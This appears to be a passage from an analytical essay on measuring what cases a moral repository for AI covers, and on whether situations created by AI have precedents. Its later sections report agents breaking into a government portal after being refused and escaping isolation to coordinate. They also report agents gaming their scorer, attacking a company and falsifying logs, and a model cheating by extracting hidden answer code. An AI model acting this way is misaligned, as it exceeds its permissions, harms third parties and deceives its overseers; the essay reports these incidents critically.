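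The builders of a moral repository can invent a situation for each missing combination and ask people to judge it, whereas a court has to wait for disputes to arrive. Adding an overlooked factor is also easier when combinations are counted separately for each question. A new factor doubles the whole-case count, but if "the replica produces new statements" belongs to a single question with four factors, only that question grows, from 16 combinations to 32. The builders still can't tell from the count that a factor is missing.

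### The Good–Turing estimate

Builders with a log of requests can estimate how often users will ask for something of a kind not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking. The builders sort N requests into situation types and count the types that appear exactly once, N1. The probability that the next request belongs to an unseen type is approximately

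N1 / N

If 60 types appear exactly once in 1,000 requests, about 6% of further requests will belong to types that haven't appeared yet. The reasoning is similar to leave-one-out testing, where each request is removed from the log in turn and compared with the other 999. For 60 of the requests, the rest of the log contains no other request of the same type, so each of those 60 would have looked new if it had arrived last.

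If 30 other types appear exactly twice, a standard 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 4% to 8%. Because the 6% is a share of requests, it could consist of a few fairly common types or hundreds of rare ones. It also excludes requests of familiar types that the repository can't settle, since a type can appear often in the log without anyone having judged it.

The result depends heavily on how the builders define the types. The table shows three ways to sort the same invented log of 1,000 requests.

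| Example of a type | Number of types | Types seen once | Estimated share of new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about grief | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Requests to imitate a dead relative | 240 | 60 | 6% |
| Requests to imitate a dead parent for a child who doesn't know | 700 | 550 | 55% |

These percentages measure coverage at different levels of detail, so no single one is correct. With 12 broad types, the log seems to cover everything, but "grief" includes both the memorial film and the mother's chatbot, which may need different verdicts. More than half of new requests look unprecedented with 700 narrow types, although an existing verdict would settle many of them.

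A type used to measure coverage should include every request that deserves the same verdict for the same reasons, and no others. Builders can check this by drawing pairs of requests from the same type and asking people to judge both. The type is too broad if the verdicts often differ, and types are too narrow if requests from different ones keep getting the same verdict for the same reason. Where a list of factors exists, builders can treat each combination of factors as a type, which at least stops them from adjusting the boundaries to get the coverage result they want.

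The method also assumes that requests arrive independently from a stream that doesn't change. If one user rewords a rare request five times, its type no longer counts as seen once and the estimate falls, so the builders should count those rewordings as one request. A changing stream is harder to correct for but easy to detect. If the estimate is 6%, about 30 of the next 500 requests should belong to new types. If 55 do, the stream has probably changed, and the old estimate was too low for current requests.

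### Do generated variants widen coverage?

Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn each seed question into several variants, which is much cheaper than collecting new questions. The variants increase the number of cases, but they may or may not help with requests that the system couldn't settle using the seeds alone.

The closest experimental parallel is Schack's work on "ghost cases", which a program makes by adapting stored cases with rules. His short overview, *Feature Deletion and Case Discovery in Case-Base Maintenance* (2023), gives the example of a property valuation system that has a case for a house without a pool. If the system also has a rule for how much a pool adds to the price, it can create a case for the same house with a pool.

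Schack tested this on five data sets after removing a region of cases from each. He compared repositories with and without ghost cases, at full size and after a program had removed the less useful cases. On four data sets, ghost cases increased the share of test problems that the system could solve relative to the original repository. The gain was 1.2 to 9.4 percentage points at full size and 7.0 to 15.8 points after the program had removed two thirds of the cases. On the fifth, which concerned cars, ghost cases reduced the share by 3.5 points at full size and 8.0 points after the program's removals.

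Ghost cases can therefore fill a hole, at least when there are stored cases around its edge. But Schack notes that they tend to land near regions that already have many cases and may not help with distant empty regions. On the housing data, he also let the program adapt ghost cases to make further ghost cases. Three rounds of adaptation filled more of a large hole than one round did.

Variants that change one detail at a time have a similar limit. Adding comfort or an unaware listener to the grandfather's poem brings the request closer to the mother's chatbot, but reaching it takes both changes. A generator that changes several factors at once could make both, but it wouldn't produce "the replica makes new statements" by working through its list of factors, since that one isn't on it. A language model might add such a detail by accident, and a careful rater might notice that it matters.

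Schack's program could also work out a price for the house with the pool, although he warns that nobody has checked such answers. No rule supplies the verdict for a moral variant, so people have to judge it before it adds any coverage. Simply copying the seed's verdict adds a case but no new judgment, and the copied verdict will be wrong whenever the changed detail matters.

Generated variants can also make several measures look better than they should. Ten variants of one seed will usually solve each other, which enlarges their coverage sets and improves the leave-one-out score. If someone mixes the variants into the request log, types that appeared once will appear eleven times and the Good–Turing estimate will fall, although users have made no new requests.

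A fair test uses real requests that the builders didn't use as seeds. Suppose the system settles 80 of 200 such requests correctly with the seeds alone, 92 after the builders add 100 judged variants, and 118 if they add 100 judged real requests instead. In that case, each variant adds about a third as much coverage as a real request. Variants could still be worth adding if real requests are hard to get or if privacy rules prevent the builders from storing them.

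### A test split by date

The most direct way to test what a repository will cover is to build it from earlier requests and score it on later ones. Splitting by date avoids a problem with random splits, which put requests from the same week on both sides, so a new kind of request in the test set usually has a similar stored case.

Suppose people have judged 1,000 real requests. The builders store 800 of them and use the other 200 for scoring. They do this twice, first choosing the 200 at random and then taking the latest 200. The results are again invented.

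| Result | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, and people agree with the verdict | 150 | 124 |
| Settled, but people disagree | 14 | 22 |
| Not settled | 36 | 54 |

The share of requests that the system settles falls from 82% to 73%. With 200 requests in each column, this difference is only just larger than chance would explain, so a real test should use more. The rise in errors matters more. The error rate among settled requests increases from 8.5% to 15%, and the system cannot identify which verdicts are wrong. A builder who reported only the share of settled requests would miss this.

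The test is valid only if everything the system uses dates from before the split, including the list of factors, the similarity cut-off and any generated variants. If someone adds a factor after reading the later requests, the system will seem better prepared for them than it was. The date limit is harder to enforce for the language model, because its training text may include discussions of situations that arose after the split.

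The people who judge the later requests, again without seeing the system's verdict, should also name anything that influenced them but is missing from the list of factors. The share of requests for which they name something is the only one of these figures that directly measures gaps in the vocabulary.

From the same data, builders can compute a few other figures at little extra cost:

- the number of cases they could delete without losing any later request that the repository now settles, which shows how much of it is redundant
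- the Good–Turing estimate from the earlier requests, next to the share of later requests that really belonged to new types
- the results for each topic separately

The builders also need to decide which gap to fill first. Counting the unsettled requests of each type is a reasonable start, but Leake and Wilson suggest that a coverage estimate can also give each uncovered problem its own weight. If 40 users a month ask for an unusual birthday message and two ask how to hide a medicine in a child's food, the builders should probably send the medicine question to the reviewers first.

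## Why situations created by AI are likely to lack precedents

A count of unsettled requests favours gaps that users have already run into. If a new AI system makes something possible next month, requests about it start at zero. There is also an argument that the repository will usually have nothing to offer when those requests arrive. It has three premises:

1. Repositories record what people have already asked and judged.
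2. AI changes what can be done faster than people's verdicts accumulate.
3. The new situations differ from old ones in factors that matter to the verdict, and not only on the surface.

The conclusion depends on all three. For example, if new situations share their decisive factors with old ones, the stored verdicts will settle the new ones no matter how fast they arrive.

### What a repository records

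Feng and colleagues started largely from existing questions and cases, and noted in 2023 that online communities had documented only a limited number and variety of requests to AI systems. Generated variants can go beyond this record, and someone who foresees a new kind of situation can show it to raters before any user encounters it. The premise therefore holds only in the weaker form that even an invented case has to start from a question someone thought to ask.

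The form of the verdicts may be a more serious limit. Raters judge five stock responses, which the team derived from the usual replies of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so all five are things a chatbot can write. None is an action, such as opening a file, spending money or stopping work when a website blocks access.

A repository in this form could hold a thousand well-judged cases about computer law and still have no verdict on what a system should do when a website blocks its access. At best, it would have verdicts on what to tell a user who asks whether bypassing the block is legal. Builders can fix this by adding actions to the list of responses, but they have to know which actions a system might take.

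### From answers to long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and running programs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task these agents can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long each task would take a skilled person who is new to the project, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

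In early 2026 this figure rose quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

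In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also says the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. Both figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

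A 40-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. METR warns that it doesn't mean an agent works alone for 40 hours, because agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. More direct evidence of long unsupervised activity comes from July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI agents kept up an unauthorized project for days.

The tests also consist mostly of software problems that a program can score, and results on ordinary work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents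 succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure for faulty tasks and tools. On METR's tests, the best model in early 2026 had an 80% success rate on tasks of about four hours.

Naam's criticism matters a lot for forecasts of when AI will replace researchers, but less for the moral argument. An agent that fails at a long task has still spent time opening files and sending messages, and can do harm along the way. A horizon is also a poor guide to how an agent got its result. METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

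### Whether verdicts keep up

New moral questions are more likely when an AI system starts to do a different kind of work, such as taking actions when it used to only answer questions, or working alongside copies of itself. METR's figures on task length don't measure such changes. A tenfold increase in task length doesn't produce ten times as many moral questions, and an agent that debugs a program for 40 hours may raise none that it didn't raise after four.

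The number of situations each verdict settles also matters. Suppose 30 new kinds of situation appear every month and reviewers judge 20 of them. If each verdict settles only its own kind, 120 kinds will be waiting after a year. If each verdict also settles one other kind, 20 verdicts settle 40 kinds a month and there is no backlog. The rate at which AI changes therefore can't establish the second premise without some idea of how similar the new situations are to each other and to old ones.

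Judgments also come late because people can't judge an incident until they know about it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. If task lengths really double every 3.6 months, they grew by about 70% in that time.

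AI may also be speeding up its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR investigated progress at Anthropic and concluded that it was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, as measured by well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Naam also cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to spending and other inputs.

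The November tests give some reason to doubt that better models will help supply the missing verdicts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Scoring an argument differs from judging a request, but both lack an answer key, and models have improved fastest where a program can check the result.

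### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Most of the factors in the case of the mother's chatbot are old. People have long judged imitations of the dead and lies told to spare a child. A medium at a séance claims to pass on new messages from a dead mother. A relative might keep writing letters in her name because a sick child asks for them. Both invent statements she never made, so people have often met the factor that was missing from the earlier list of four.

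The letters differ from the chatbot in who composes the words. The relative chooses each sentence, can see that the boy is upset, and can stop. With the chatbot, the family agrees to the whole conversation before anyone knows what it will contain, and nobody reads a reply before the boy does. If the chatbot tells him that his mother wants him to forgive his father, neither the family nor anyone at the company that made the model chose that lie. A verdict on the letters depends partly on the relative's judgment about what to write, but no person makes that judgment for the chatbot's replies.

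Consent is also harder to apply. A man who agrees to a recording of his poem knows what people will hear. The mother could at most have agreed to a style of speech and a set of memories, and in the invented case nobody asked her. An old case on consent might still settle the matter if people think a relative's agreement is enough for anything said in good faith. Others may think consent has to cover the actual words, in which case a relative's agreement would not be enough.

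A chatbot can also keep up the imitation every night for years, whereas a person writing letters would tire. Duration is a matter of degree, so it may only add weight to a familiar factor. But if each case in the repository involves a single film or recording, the cases give little guidance on how much weight to add.

### The Australian portal

The Australian incident is less new than it looks. OpenAI had been giving its models questions about Australian health data and government spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that an agent requested information from a Medicare statistics portal, was denied, and found a way around the restriction. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, confirms that the agent opened both public and non-public files. Officials believed it had not accessed any personal information.

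OpenAI's model also visited three other Australian government websites, and officials described those visits as authorized access to public information. The purpose was the same in both cases, so the moral difference lies in the refusal, a factor that long predates AI. Suppose a repository has a case in which a researcher climbs through the window of a locked archive to finish a report on public spending, and people judged this wrong because the archive had refused her entry. That case would be enough to settle what the agent should have done. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, made a similar comparison when he said the AI "scaled the fence".

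The archive case doesn't settle who is to blame. The researcher knew the door was locked and decided to climb in, whereas OpenAI said that its models' actions were not intended, and nobody can usefully fine an agent. Many old cases concern whether one party is responsible for what another does, but they reach different answers. People usually blame the owner of a dog that is known to bite, but are less inclined to blame an employer for an employee who breaks into a building on a whim. An agent resembles the dog because it can't pay for the damage itself, and the employee because people can give it rules in words, which it may then break. Unlike that employee, though, the agent in Australia broke in while working on an assigned task. Neither case involves a system whose developer trained it, set the task and ran the exercise.

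A case-based assistant doesn't need an answer if it only has to stop when a website refuses access, but it does if a user asks whether his company must apologize for what its agent did or whether he may keep the data the agent brought back.

### Hundreds of agents acting together

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were many copies of several models, and they were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring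 worked.

People have long cheated on tests, broken into companies and plotted with others. The faulty tasks also have a familiar parallel in pupils who cheat because their teacher set an exam nobody could pass. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This has precedents too, since people have judged many cases about destroyed evidence.

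The relation between the agents is less familiar. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. If the agents had been working for different customers, these ones would have sacrificed their customers' interests to help strangers' agents, much as a lawyer might neglect one client to help a colleague's. But the lawyer and her colleague are two people with their own reputations and consciences, so a court would treat the colleague's agreement as a second person's decision. It isn't clear that agreement between copies of the same model provides a second opinion.

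The number of agents that follow a verdict can also change what it permits. Suppose a locksmith tries a neighbour's door without asking, to see whether the lock is safe, and people approve because he means well and does no damage. If a system stores this as a precedent for AI agents, thousands of copies may retrieve it at once and try thousands of doors. People who thought they were judging one act would in effect have approved a policy. Old cases about collective harm, such as overfishing, do deal with many small acts that add up. But they concern people who decide separately, so some can hold back when others go too far, whereas copies that follow the same precedent are likely to go too far together.

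Missing precedents probably didn't cause either incident. METR describes agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks, and the Australian portal had refused access. An agent that continues after recognizing a limit needs better training or tighter controls, and adding cases to its repository won't help if it doesn't follow them.

### Old situations under new descriptions

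A sceptic could use these examples to argue that situations created by AI do have precedents. Described by their factors, the examples consist mostly of deception, trespass, cheating and negligence, which people have judged for centuries. Someone who finds them unprecedented may be mistaking an unfamiliar setting for an unfamiliar question, which is also how a text search goes wrong. Courts have applied old rules to new machines before, as when they extended a rule about hidden dangers to cars. The sceptic could add that a careful list of factors usually makes a situation look less new, because whatever seemed strange turns out to resemble part of an older dispute.

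This is right about much of what an agent should do. It should not break in after a refusal, tamper with evidence or cheat on a test, and a reasonable stock of human cases would determine all three verdicts. If most requests that involve AI are like this, the third premise is false for most of them, and improving the repository's descriptions is more important than adding new verdicts.

The sceptic's argument is weaker where the old verdict depended on something about the people involved that nobody recorded. Nearly every human case has an actor who chose the act, a consenting party who knew roughly what would happen, and a limited number of people who could do the same. Raters had no reason to list these as factors because they hardly ever varied, but with AI they do. If people think "nobody chose these words" counts against the mother's chatbot, some verdicts that looked forced will become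 open.

Responsibility, consent and scale can vary when an AI is involved, but people may decide that the variation doesn't change the right verdict, so it would be a mistake to treat every situation involving an AI as unsettled. Builders can test whether the variation matters with matched pairs of cases. One group of raters judges a researcher who gets around a website's refusal, and another judges an agent that does the same thing for the same purpose. Both groups say whether the act was acceptable, who should answer for it and why. If the groups agree about the act for the same reasons and disagree about who should answer for it, the system can reuse the old verdicts on conduct but has to escalate questions of blame. Further pairs could vary the number of copies of the agent or how much the consenting person knew.

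### How to check the conclusion

The three premises give a reason to expect poor coverage, but they don't measure it. METR's horizons track what agents can do, and the two incidents are a small sample, chosen because they were striking. Neither compares the share of AI-related requests that a repository can settle with the share for other requests. Feng and colleagues' legal repository can't provide that comparison until its cases have verdicts.

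Builders with a judged repository could run the date-split test and report results for AI-related requests separately. They would have to define that category narrowly, because a request for help with a chatbot's code involves AI but probably raises no new moral question, and including many such requests would make coverage look better than it is.

Timing can mislead them in the other direction. AI-related requests are likely to be more recent than others, and repositories tend to cover recent requests worse whatever their topic. In these invented results, the repository settles AI-related requests less often overall, although it does equally well on both groups within each period:

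| Requests settled | AI-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier months | 40 of 50 (80%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Latest months | 90 of 150 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| All months | 130 of 200 (65%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |

The ten-point gap in the bottom row comes entirely from the dates of the requests. The repository is equally out of date on everything else, but a builder who saw only that row might commission hundreds of new cases about AI alone. If the gap remained among requests from the same months, it would be evidence that the repository covers AI-related situations less well. The raters' reasons would then help explain the gap by showing whether the unsettled requests depend on responsibility, consent and scale or on ordinary factors that the repository lacks.
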